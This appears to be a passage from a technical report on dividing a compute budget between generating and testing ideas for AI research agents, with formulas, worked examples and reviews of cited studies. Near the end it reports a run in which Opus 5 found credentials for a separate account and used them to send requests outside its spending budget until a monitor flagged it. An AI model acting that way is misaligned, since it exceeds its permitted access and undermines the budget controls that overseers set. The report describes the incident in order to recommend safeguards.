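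A team doesn't need to balance these gains exactly. If it tests every shortlisted idea twice, generating 500 ideas gives 2.24, 1,000 gives 2.28 and 1,500 gives 2.26. *Economic optimization of full-sib test group size and genotyping effort* found that moderate changes to the split also made little difference in salmon breeding. At the best split, an extra euro bought about 10% more gain in one pair of activities than in the other.

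The rule also gives the share of the budget to spend on ideas:

share for ideas ≈ ρ × (i − z) ÷ (0.4 × v ÷ √(v + s² ÷ r))

The 0.4 is roughly how fast m(n) rises with the natural logarithm of n when a team tests a few dozen ideas. In the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.39 ÷ 0.31, or about 38%. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives about 15%. A better judge justifies spending more on ideas because the team can make better use of a large pool.

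The price of an idea affects this share only through i − z, so it mostly changes how many ideas the team can buy. If ideas cost $20 instead of $2, the team can afford to generate 75 and test each once, for an expected quality of 1.70. Generating 150 and testing the best 50 once raises that to 1.84. Testing each idea twice is again better, with an expected quality of 1.78 for 42 unscreened ideas and 1.98 for the best 25 of 150. At the higher price, the team generates 150 ideas instead of 1,000 but spends half the budget on them instead of a third.

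Screening also requires a better judge when ideas are expensive. Screening 150 expensive ideas and testing 25 of them twice beats testing 42 unscreened ideas twice only if the correlation is above about 0.13. When ideas cost $2, screening 1,000 and testing 33 of them twice beats testing 49 unscreened ideas twice once the correlation is above about 0.06.

*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs experiments from a single token budget. Planning, including reflection on earlier results, took 38% of the tokens. The paper compares this agent with AutoResearch, which keeps refining one line of work. Across six programming tasks with three searches each, both agents earned an average reward of 0.436, but the planning agent made 21.6 attempts per search and AutoResearch made 28.4. If each attempt also needed a $60 GPU run, planning would have saved about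 $410 per search.

On one of those tasks, speeding up a database, the planning agent beat AutoResearch only with a larger budget. It scored 0.42 to AutoResearch's 0.52 with 250,000 tokens, and 0.57 to 0.54 with a million. Two other tasks showed no such pattern, and Yu and colleagues leave open when an agent should plan further instead of running the next experiment.

### Repeats against breadth

For a search of this size, the number of tests per idea should be roughly one to three times the ratio of noise variance to quality variance, and never less than one. When the variances are equal, two or three tests per idea work about equally well. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of quality, the ratio is four, and it is best to test about 11 ideas six times each. If the noise has half the standard deviation of quality, one test per idea is enough.

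Repeating tests is especially worthwhile when they are cheap. On Chen and colleagues' small models, a method cost $6.40 in inference and at most $5.40 to test, so testing 150 methods once would cost up to $1,770. If noise were as large as the spread in quality, that would give an expected quality of 1.87. The same money would pay for 78 methods tested three times each, which would give 2.09. However, this comparison ignores that an agent that tries half as many methods has fewer results to learn from. The published results also don't give the noise for most of the ten failures.

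A larger budget should go mostly into more ideas. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) proves, for a related problem, that the bound on the error is lowest when the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the budget. Similarly, in the formula for testing every idea, multiplying the budget by a hundred raises the best number of repeats only from two to about five.

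The answer changes if many ideas come close to a ceiling on quality. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies a searcher who can always try something new but cannot try everything. If quality is spread evenly up to a ceiling, the number of ideas should grow with the square root of the number of tests. With a hundred times as many tests, the searcher should try ten times as many ideas and test each one ten times as often. If near-best ideas are rare enough, the number of ideas should grow almost in proportion to the number of tests.

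*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about research agents and treats testing ideas as their main expense. If one research direction in 20 is competitive, an agent needs to try about 46 different directions to have a 90% chance of including a competitive one. In the $6,000 example, 33 different directions would give an 82% chance and 66 would give 97%. The longer shortlist is therefore better when successes are rare, as in the earlier breakthrough example, even though repeats are better under the normal model.

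In breeding, the best split between the number of candidates and the tests per candidate also depends on how much each test reveals. In a livestock simulation with 14,000 offspring available for tests, *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* found it best to test 112 candidates with 125 offspring each, since one animal is weak evidence about its parent. But *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* cites earlier work in which larger populations beat replication when genetic screens and field tests cost about the same. The plants in that work shared genetic markers, so each new plant also gave evidence about the others. Research ideas that share a mechanism may work the same way, so that testing several variants partly repeats the same test.

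Repeats are more useful if they vary the conditions that cause noise. Marulanda and colleagues used one plot at each location, because adding another location is more informative than adding a second plot at the same location. For a training method, the equivalent is to retrain with a new random seed and a new sample of data. Scoring the same trained model again reduces only the noise in scoring.

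### Which inputs matter most

The judge's correlation matters most, because it determines whether a large pool of ideas is worth generating. The next table compares four plans, all of which test each shortlisted idea twice.

| True correlation | 49 ideas, all tested | 400 ideas, best 43 tested | 1,000 ideas, best 33 tested | 1,500 ideas, best 25 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
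| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 2.39 | 2.55 | 2.59 |

A team that knows little about its judge could reasonably start with 400 ideas. That plan loses only 0.04 if the judge is useless and 0.07 if the correlation is 0.3.

The noise estimate matters almost as much. If the noise really has a standard deviation of 2, the plan to test 33 ideas twice gives 1.79, while testing 11 ideas six times gives 1.95. Overestimating the noise does less harm. If the standard deviation is really 0.5, testing 33 ideas twice gives 2.54, while testing 66 ideas once gives 2.59.

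The cost of a test should include failed runs. Si and colleagues found success rates of 84% and 42% with two programmers. At those rates, a $60 attempt costs $71 or $143 per usable result.

### What a small pilot can measure

A pilot can replace some of these guesses with measurements:

1. Generate a first batch of ideas, have the judge score them, and record the full cost of each.
2. Choose six ideas at random and test each twice, with a fresh training run each time. Choosing the judge's favourites would distort the estimate of how much quality varies.
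3. Take the difference between the two results for each idea, square it, average the squares and halve the answer. This estimates the noise variance.
4. Calculate the variance of the six average scores and subtract half the noise variance. This estimates the variance of quality.
5. Put the new costs and variances into the formulas.

Suppose the average squared difference is 18 and the variance of the average scores is 20.5. The noise variance is then 18/2 = 9, and the variance of quality is 20.5 − 9/2 = 16. The standard deviation is therefore 3 points for noise and 4 points for quality, so s = 3/4 = 0.75.

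This pilot costs $720, or 12% of the budget. It lowers the expected result from 2.28 to 2.24 at worst, because the six ideas remain candidates. Doubling the pilot would lower it to 2.18 at worst, which is a lot to give up for the extra precision.

Six pairs give only a rough estimate of noise. If the estimated standard deviation is 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2. That is precise enough to catch a serious mistake, such as planning to test each idea only once when the noise is several times larger than the differences between ideas. A team with logs of repeated runs from earlier projects should use those as well.

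A pilot this small can't measure the judge's correlation, and at $60 each, even 50 tests would cost half the budget. The team can instead estimate the correlation from old leaderboards, as before, or from cheaper versions of the same tests. Otherwise, it should choose a plan that works tolerably well across the range of plausible correlations.

### How the plan can fail

The formulas treat each idea as a separate draw, so they overestimate quality when there are duplicates. Suppose the 1,000 proposals contain 200 distinct ideas, each appearing five times. If the team removes the duplicates before testing each of the best 33 twice, the expected quality is 2.07 instead of 2.28. If it doesn't, identical ideas will tend to reach the shortlist together, leaving only about seven distinct ideas and an expected quality of 1.9 at best.

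Near-duplicates are harder to remove. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. These methods differed in their details, so a filter for repeated text would keep many of them. But if they succeed or fail for mostly the same reasons, their quality will vary less than that of unrelated ideas, and a larger pool will add less than the formulas predict.

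A judge that favours safe ideas can make results worse even when its scores correlate positively with quality. Suppose the judge's top 33 of 1,000 ideas have the predicted average quality, but their standard deviation is only 0.5 because the judge rejected both the likely failures and the unusual successes. Testing them twice gives an expected quality of 1.27, compared with 1.83 from testing 49 ideas without a judge. In this example, screening gives a worse result than not screening once the shortlist's standard deviation falls below about 0.76.

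The risk is realistic because current models underestimate large effects, as the previous section described. The six random ideas in the pilot provide some protection. If their results vary much more than those of the shortlisted ideas, the judge is probably removing the extremes, and the team should choose more ideas at random.

Costs can also rise during the search. New ideas become more expensive as duplicates become more common, and Chen and colleagues found that methods grew more complex during a run for all ten failures. GPU prices can rise too. If tests became 38% more expensive after the team had generated its 1,000 ideas, it could test only 24 of them twice, and the expected quality would fall to 2.21. Leaving some slack is also sensible, because a run that exceeds the budget may produce nothing. In Meng and colleagues' set-up, for example, training stops partway when the money runs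 out.

### Comparison with optimal computing budget allocation

Simulation researchers have studied a related problem since the 1990s. An engineer might have ten designs for a factory and a noisy simulation of each, and want to find the best design with a limited number of runs. A standard method, Chun-Hung Chen's optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), gives more runs to designs whose results are noisy or close to the leader's.

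Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, set out the rule. Let dᵢ be how far idea i trails the leader, σᵢ the standard deviation of its test noise and nᵢ its number of tests. For any two ideas i and j other than the leader,

nᵢ ÷ nⱼ = (σᵢ ÷ dᵢ)² ÷ (σⱼ ÷ dⱼ)²

The leader, b, receives

n_b = σ_b × √(sum of nᵢ² ÷ σᵢ² over the other ideas)

Suppose three ideas trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 points, all four have equal noise, and there are 75 tests to share. OCBA gives 33 tests to the leader and 32, 8 and 2 to the others. An equal split would give each idea about 19 tests and waste many of them on the idea that is 4 points behind.

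OCBA requires estimates of the gaps and the noise, so it starts with a few tests of every idea. The procedure that Hong and colleagues describe starts with at least five per idea. For 66 ideas, that would take 330 tests and cost $19,800, more than three times the whole budget in the example. After generating 1,000 ideas, the team could afford five tests each for only 13 of them. The version in *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) can start with two per idea, but testing 33 ideas twice would use all the money. If noise in the pilot looks about the same for every idea, the team can use one shared estimate of it and start with a single test of each.

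The two methods also have different goals. Standard OCBA maximises the chance of choosing the best idea, so an idea 0.1 points behind the leader gets 100 times as many tests as one a full point behind. But a team that cares about safety gains would lose almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal ideas. The alternative is to minimise the expected opportunity cost, which is the average gap in value between the best idea and the chosen one. *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022) notes that risk-neutral people usually prefer this measure, and Hong and colleagues describe versions of OCBA that use it.

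The difference in goals matters most for long lists. *Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization* (2024) explains that with a fixed number of tests per idea, the chance of choosing the best idea approaches zero as the list grows. But under the normal model, the expected quality of the chosen idea keeps rising. A team that judged its plan by the chance of finding the best idea might stop generating ideas too early.

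OCBA also starts from a fixed list of ideas and leaves out the compute needed to generate more, so it can't determine how many to generate. Its standard rule assumes a budget that grows without limit, and *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) shows that the best division of compute among ideas is different when the budget is small.

A team can combine the two methods by using the one-shot formulas to decide how many ideas to generate and shortlist, testing each shortlisted idea once, and then using an OCBA-style rule to decide which ideas to test again. The team then doesn't have to fix the number of repeats in advance, which *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) found difficult because the best number depended on the problem. Choi and colleagues tested similar flexibility in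 a research agent that normally chose how many ideas to try in parallel in each round. On a task to speed up part of a language model, the agent's score fell from 90.5% to 88.1% when they replaced that choice with a fixed schedule of five rounds of five ideas.

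## Run tests in stages and move the budget as results arrive

The one-shot plan for the $6,000 budget tests 33 ideas twice each regardless of the first results, so many of the second tests go to ideas that are already far behind. With the same 66 tests, the team could test 44 ideas once and then test only the best 11 twice more. This raises the expected quality of the winner from 2.28 to about 2.43 standard deviations above average, because more ideas are tested and the leading ones get three tests instead of two.

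Waiting for results doesn't have to take long. A $60 test runs for about 11 hours on one H200, so a team with enough GPUs to run each stage's tests in parallel could finish both stages in about 22 hours. Running all 66 tests one after another would take about 30 days.

### Successive halving

Successive halving extends this plan to more stages. It divides the budget equally between rounds, shares each round's part equally among the remaining ideas, and drops the worse half after each round. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) gives the amount each idea receives in a round, rounded down to a whole unit:

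units per idea = total budget ÷ (ideas left × number of rounds)

The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the starting number of ideas. With 64 ideas and 384 units, there are six rounds of 64 units:

| Round | Ideas left | Units for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 |

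An equal split would give every idea 6 units. Under halving, half of the ideas get one unit and then drop out, while the last two get 32 units each in the final round alone. The method works well if one unit is enough to spot most of the ideas that can't win.

A unit of the budget might be one run of a test, a stretch of training or a share of the training data. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains how many units a comparison needs. Suppose two methods would score 60 and 70 after full training. An early comparison is sure to rank them correctly once each score is less than 5 points from its final value. If the final scores would be 60 and 62, each has to be less than 1 point away. Tests therefore need to run longer when ideas have similar final scores or when scores settle slowly, which leaves compute for fewer ideas.

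A team often doesn't know in advance how quickly good ideas will show themselves. Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times with different starting points. In this version, a full test takes 81 units and each round keeps the best third:

| Ideas at the start | Units in the first round | Ideas that reach a full test |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
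| 5 | 81 | 5 |

The last row uses no early stopping. When Li and colleagues tuned a small image-recognition network, starting with 27 settings worked best, and the full Hyperband procedure did nearly as well. On three harder image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than trying settings at random.

Hedging can give worse results, though. On two of those three tasks, repeating only the most aggressive version did much better than anything else, including Hyperband. A team that knows early results are reliable for its kind of test should use that version instead of hedging. *DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband also picks settings at random, without using the results of earlier ones. A research agent can do better by reading each round's results before it proposes new ideas.

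### When the cheap test misleads

Different ways of reducing a test's compute carry different risks. Using a random sample of the benchmark questions adds noise but doesn't favour any method on average. Shorter training and smaller models can change how the methods rank. For example, if the test ends early, a method that quickly reaches a score of 50 and stays there will beat one that starts at 30 and finishes at 70, however often the team repeats the test.

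Noise alone can still make a candidate look much better than it is. Meng and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, try to improve a copy of itself. The agent compared candidates on six tasks, where the original model scored 0.58 and the best candidate 0.75. On all 37 tasks, the original scored 0.567 and the chosen candidate 0.563. The agent had also cancelled the full evaluation of another candidate, so nobody knows whether that one was better.

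The earlier formulas show how good a cheap test has to be. In the $6,000 example, suppose the team generates 1,000 ideas for $2,000 and gives the judge's best 132 a quick test at $10 each. It then has enough money to give the best 22 two full tests each. The result depends on the correlation between the quick test's score and an idea's true quality at full scale:

| Correlation of the quick test | Expected quality of the winner |
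|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.3 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 |
| 0.7 | 2.53 |

The quick test beats the one-shot plan if its correlation is above about 0.25, but it needs a correlation a little above 0.4 to beat the two-stage plan that uses only full tests. If the rankings tend to reverse at full scale, as in the top row, the quick test does much more harm than a useless one, because it removes the good ideas.

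A team can watch for this by running the full tests on two or three randomly chosen rejected ideas. If those ideas do as well as the ones that passed, the quick test isn't helping and the team should drop it. This check uses about a tenth of the full tests.

### Which idea to test next, and when to stop

Successive halving treats all ideas alike until it has results for them. But an agent usually expects more from some ideas than from others, and some cost more to test. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which a searcher faces closed boxes, pays a fee to open each one, and finally keeps the best prize found. Each box has a reservation value, z, which solves

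cost of the test = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the unknown value of the idea, and E is the average over its possible values. The right-hand side is the expected improvement from testing the idea when the searcher already has a result worth z. With that result in hand, the expected improvement would just offset the compute the test uses.

If an idea is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation gives a reservation value of z = R − cost ÷ p. Suppose each test costs 6. An idea with a 10% chance of being worth 100 has a reservation value of 100 − 60 = 40. An idea with a 50% chance of being worth 50 has a reservation value of 50 − 12 = 38. Weitzman's rule is to test the idea with the highest reservation value first, which here is the one with a 10% chance of success.

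Testing the long shot first has an expected net value of 21.1, compared with 21.0 for testing the safer idea first, even though the long shot alone has a net value of only 4 and the safer idea 19. This is because a success with the long shot ends the search, and a failure leaves the safer idea still available. The order makes little difference here, but leaving out the long shot would lower the expected net value by about 2.

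Only the part of the distribution above z affects the reservation value, so how badly an idea could fail doesn't affect its place in the order. Weitzman concludes that low-probability, high-payoff ideas should be prime candidates for early tests. For example, a refinement of a known method might have an expected quality of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a new mechanism has an expected quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one unit of quality is worth $2,000 and a test costs $60, the reservation values are about 1.07 for the refinement and 1.49 for the new mechanism. An agent should therefore test the new mechanism first, although ranking by expected quality would put it second.

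The searcher stops testing once the best result so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every untested idea. If that result is 1.2, the refinement is no longer worth testing, but the new mechanism still is.

Reservation values can also help decide whether to generate another idea. Weitzman shows that if the supply of similar boxes never runs out, z equals the expected net value of the whole search. In the earlier example, each idea costs $10 to produce and test and a standard deviation of quality is worth $2,000, so the reservation value is 2.19 standard deviations, or about $4,380. The agent should keep generating and testing ideas until one exceeds 2.19 standard deviations, which takes 70 ideas on average.

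That is close to the 75 ideas in the one-shot plan, but the expected net value is about $330 higher because the agent stops early when it gets lucky and otherwise continues. The total cost is less predictable, however, since one search in ten would need more than 160 ideas.

### The limits of Weitzman's rule and its recent use

Weitzman proved that the rule is optimal if a test reveals an idea's value exactly, the values are independent, the searcher knows their distributions, tests run one at a time, and no new ideas appear during the search. Most of these assumptions fail for research ideas. If several ideas share a mechanism, one result is evidence about all of them, so an idea that resembles many others may deserve an earlier test. Weitzman thought this plausible but found no simple rule for it.

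A fixed budget can also change the order of the tests. If the searcher in the example could run only one test, the safer idea would be the better choice. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops the assumption that the searcher must test an idea before adopting it, which can change both the order of the tests and when to stop.

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these problems. Bayesian optimisation fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Xie and colleagues recalculate every reservation value from the updated model after each test, so a result for one idea changes the expectations for similar ones. When ideas are related, the method is an approximation and is no longer provably optimal.

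They also prove that Weitzman's rule extends to a searcher who must stay within a budget on average. The searcher multiplies every cost by a factor λ, which is larger when the budget is smaller. In the example, setting λ to 2 lowers the long shot's reservation value from 40 to −2 and the safer idea's from 38 to 26. A team with a small budget should therefore test only the safer idea.

A common alternative is to rank tests by expected improvement divided by cost. Suppose one test costs $1 with an expected gain of $2, and another costs $60 with an expected gain of $100. This ratio ranks the $1 test higher, even though its expected net gain is $1 and the $60 test's is $40. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of ranking can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it spends too much on cheap tests of little value. In their experiments, reservation values matched or beat the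 strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty, but had no clear advantage on very easy or very hard ones.

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds a matching rule, which is to stop when no remaining experiment has an expected improvement worth the compute it would use. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (2026) applies reservation values to searches that offer both low-compute and high-compute versions of a test, as most research agents' searches do.

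### Noisy tests and the knowledge gradient

When tests are noisy, the choice also includes whether to repeat a test. The knowledge gradient prices each possible next test by how much it should improve the final choice:

knowledge gradient = (expected estimate for the best idea after the test) − (estimate for the best idea now)

This is the expected value of sample information for a single test. Suppose quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, one standard deviation of quality is worth $2,000, and a test costs $60. The agent has tested several ideas once each, and the highest estimated quality is 1.2.

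| Next test | Estimated quality now | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The leader again | 1.2 | $164 |
| A close rival again | 1.0 | $164 |
| A weaker rival again | 0.2 | $2 |
| A new idea | 0 | $26 |

The agent should repeat the test on the leading idea or the close second, since either result could change which of them it picks. Testing a new idea isn't worthwhile yet at $60 per test, but it would be if tests cost $20.

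Hong and colleagues report that the procedure finds the true best idea as the budget grows without limit, and that there is a bound on how far it falls short with a finite budget. *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes* (2016) cites experiments in which the procedure did well when tests were expensive, especially in the first few rounds.

The main weakness of the knowledge gradient is that it considers only the next test. In the opening example, one imperfect test was worth nothing for an idea with a 2% chance of working, because the idea would not be worth adopting even if it passed. Two passes in a row would raise that chance to 57%, but an agent using the knowledge gradient would never run the first test, however little compute it took, and so would never reach the second. A team with very noisy tests should estimate the value of tests in groups of two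 or three.

### PrimeScientist and a shared budget

All these rules require estimates of each idea's likely value, and an agent with a fast-growing list of ideas may not have good estimates. Yu and colleagues built PrimeScientist, the planning agent from the previous section, to work with rougher ones. They compare it with six other research agents and find it is the only one that counts planning and execution against the same token budget.

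PrimeScientist keeps its research plans in a tree. One model, called the reflector, writes the plans, and a coding agent carries them out. At each step, the system moves down the tree to one plan. If that plan is untested, the coding agent runs it. If it already has a result, the reflector reads the result and writes up to three different follow-ups. The choice of plan therefore also determines whether the next tokens go to ideas or to tests.

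The value of a branch is the average score of its tested plans. For an untested plan, the system multiplies the value of the parent branch by the square root of the reflector's own forecast. It then picks among branches at random, with probabilities proportional to

value^α, where α = min(1 ÷ r, 10)

and r is the share of the budget left. Early on, α is close to 1 and the weaker branches still get a fair number of turns. As the money runs out, α rises and the best branch gets nearly all of them. With two branches worth 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities change as follows:

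| Budget left | α | Chance of picking the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 88% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 98% |

The system also drops a follow-up plan if it scores more than 0.05 below the value of its parent branch. This saves tokens, but if the test is noisy, the system could discard a good plan after one unlucky run.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, giving each system GPT-5 and 1.5 million tokens per task. In FIRE-Bench, an agent tries to rediscover published findings about AI models and is scored on how well its conclusions match the originals. In AutoLab, the goal is to produce faster or smaller programs.

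| Benchmark | Agent | Average score | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, 12 tasks | PrimeScientist | 0.774 | 13.3 |
| FIRE-Bench, 12 tasks | AutoResearch | 0.702 | 27.0 |
| AutoLab, 8 tasks | PrimeScientist | 0.482 | 10.0 |
| AutoLab, 8 tasks | AutoResearch | 0.443 | 17.5 |

These scores come from one search per task, and single tasks account for much of the difference. On FIRE-Bench, PrimeScientist did better on six tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. Leaving out the task with the largest gain reduces PrimeScientist's lead from 0.072 to 0.027. On AutoLab, the whole lead comes from one task with an accuracy threshold, on which AutoResearch scored zero. On the other seven tasks, the two systems averaged 0.505 and 0.506. The repeated searches with a smaller model, described earlier, also ended in a tie.

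The number of attempts fell much more consistently, with PrimeScientist making fewer on 23 of 24 tasks across three benchmarks. But both agents had the same token budget, and PrimeScientist made fewer attempts partly because planning used 38% of its tokens, leaving 62% for the coding agent. Fewer attempts save money only if each attempt also uses something outside the token budget, such as GPU time.

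The rule budgets tokens rather than GPU hours, so it doesn't account for differences in what experiments cost to run. In Chen and colleagues' search on the 72-billion-parameter model, an idea cost $36 in inference and its test cost $320, so a token budget would have covered about a tenth of the spending. Yu and colleagues note that the same formulation would work with all costs in dollars, which a safety team would need.

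Planning also needs a minimum budget to be useful. One round of follow-up plans used between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, so a budget of 250,000 could be used up in one or two rounds. That may explain why PrimeScientist lost the database task at that budget, with a score of 0.42 to 0.52. It still trailed at 500,000 tokens, 0.47 to 0.51, but led at 750,000, 0.52 to 0.49.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the changing exponent helped by replacing only the selection rule on six tasks with GPT-5-mini. The adaptive rule averaged 0.537, compared with 0.507 for a constant exponent of 10, 0.502 for uniform random selection, and 0.452 for a constant exponent of 3. The adaptive rule had three searches per task and the others had two. An exponent of 3 is more selective than random choice and less selective than an exponent of 10, yet it scored lowest, which suggests that noise explains a good part of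 these differences. Becoming more selective as the budget runs out is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for the exact formula.

### Writing out the whole experiment

Rules like these choose among experiments, so they assume that the agent has specified each experiment exactly. For example, an ablation removes part of a system to see what that part contributes, but the instruction "run an ablation" leaves open which parts to remove and how many times to repeat the run. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much those details matter.

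They created 30 simulated research problems. In each, a language model had improved on some datasets, and the agent had to find out which of six components was responsible. An experiment could remove any combination of components and repeat each condition between 2 and 12 times, which gives 693 possible designs. Each design used 1 unit of the budget, plus 0.6 for each component removed and 0.35 for each repeat. Removing all six with nine repeats used 7.75 units, just within the largest budget of 8.

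Arxidin and colleagues scored each design by its expected information gain divided by its cost. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about the explanation:

information gain = entropy now − expected entropy after the result

A design that exceeded the budget scored zero, and the best design within it scored 100%. The agents gave different amounts of detail, and a fixed program filled in whatever they left out.

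| What the agent specified | DeepSeek | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the action | 13% | 13% |
| Component to study | 25% | 25% |
| Complete design | 74–77% | 53–61% |
| Complete design and a prediction | 73–77% | 49–58% |

The ranges cover different reasoning settings. Neither more reasoning effort nor asking for a prediction measurably helped DeepSeek. A one-line version of the complete design kept the whole gain. Attaching a long explanation to an action name didn't help, because the program read only the name.

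The 13% reflects the program more than the models, since any model that supplied only a name got the same generic experiments. A capable coding agent might fill in the gaps more sensibly. The problems were also simulated and the budget was in abstract units, so the percentages don't predict savings in GPU time. Still, when the design isn't stated, whoever runs the experiment decides how to spend the budget, and a one-line specification takes almost no effort to write.

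People with research experience mostly agreed with the measure. Eighteen participants compared proposed experiments in a separate set of 60 scenarios based on published papers, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 with information per cost. Nobody ran the experiments, so the result shows agreement only about proposals.

Information per unit of compute also differs from the value of information. An experiment can show which component caused an improvement, but it has no value for the team's choice of method if the result wouldn't change that choice. Because the measure is a ratio, it can also favour experiments that use little compute over better ones that use more, like the ranking that Xie and colleagues criticise.

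### Explicit rules or the agent's discretion

A capable agent could perhaps make these decisions itself. Meng and colleagues tested something close to this when they gave each of six agents $500 for each of five benchmarks and let it spend the money as it liked. The agents spent very different amounts of their $2,500. The last column shows the average share of the gap to a perfect score that each agent closed.

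| Agent | Spent | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 21% |

Spending doesn't explain the order of the first four, but GPT-6 Sol stopped too soon. It left 94% of its money unspent, and on two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing any evaluation of it. More money wouldn't have helped it, and none of the four runs with a doubled budget spent the full amount. In one of them, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much as before and scored 6 points lower. Each of these results is from a single run.

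*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on how agents choose experiments. Agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome by spending a fixed budget on observations and experiments. The right approach is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others constant. Across 3,802 attempts in the simpler version of the task, 94% of the traceable errors came from the choice of experiments rather than the final reasoning.

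When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it found exactly the right variables in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9 of 15. When it had to select experiments itself, it often chose uncontrolled ones.

A budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%. But the agent used the money to test more variables, and even with the largest budget it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. Better analysis helped more than extra spending in that setting, since the agent did better with four basic statistical tools and the smallest budget than with no tools and the largest.

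Two rules led agents to run more controlled experiments. The first limited how much data the agent could buy at once. It raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the share of exactly correct answers from 21% to 64%. The best limit was close to the sample size a statistician would have calculated. The second rule was a written five-step procedure. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt, and gave exactly correct answers 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

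GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without a written procedure, so rules may matter less as models improve. But two other models also ran controlled experiments by habit and scored only 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three models that followed the written procedure. A team can check its own agent's logs for missing comparisons, single runs and unspent money before it decides which rules to impose.

This seems compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that agents did worse with a fixed workflow, because that workflow dictated the steps for every idea. Liu and colleagues' rules set only how much compute to allocate at a time and what form a valid comparison must take. The agent still decided what to investigate and in what order. Choi and colleagues' agent also did worse when a fixed schedule replaced its own choices.

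The evidence therefore favours setting rules for how much to test and how to compare ideas, while letting the agent choose the ideas. For the $6,000 search, the team could require a one-line design and price before every test, give every idea in the first batch one full test before any idea gets a second, and end the search only when no remaining test is worth its price. The agent would still diagnose failures and decide when to repair a crashed run. No study has tested this combination, so a team should first compare it, on a small budget, with letting the agent work without these rules.

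The agent shouldn't be able to get around the budget rules. Meng and colleagues paid for the research agent's inference separately from the $500 budget. In one run, Opus 5 found the credentials for that separate account and checked whether using them changed its balance. It then sent 15 successful requests to other models outside the budget, costing six cents in total, before a monitoring agent raised the alarm and the researchers stopped the run. If generating ideas is free and running tests is not, an agent has a reason to move work to the free account. The budget should therefore cover both, and the agent should have no access to accounts outside it.

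## Correct the split when the safety measure is only a proxy

Every expected gain so far has been a gain on the benchmark that scored the ideas. A team that wants safer models gets only part of it. If proxy scores and the real property are jointly normal across the ideas, and we measure each in its own standard deviations, then

expected gain in real safety = validity × expected gain on the proxy

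The plan that generated 1,000 ideas and tested the best 33 twice had an expected proxy gain of 2.28. With a validity of 0.5, the expected gain in real safety is 1.14.

Imperfect validity multiplies the expected gain from every plan by the same factor, so it lowers the value of searching without changing the best way to divide money between ideas and tests. In the earlier example, a standard deviation was worth $2,000 and the best stopping point was about 75 ideas. With a validity of 0.5, a standard deviation on the proxy is worth $1,000, and the best stopping point falls to about 40. The best split does change if the team can also spend money on raising validity.

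### Validity against volume

The best of 50 noise-free tests averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. That gives a real gain of 1.12 at a validity of 0.5 and 1.35 at a validity of 0.6. If validity stayed at 0.5, the team would need a best score of 2.70 to reach 1.35, which takes about 175 tests.

The same improvement is worth far more when the proxy is poor:

| Rise in validity, with 50 tests | Tests needed for the same gain at the old validity |
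|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | about 1,600 |
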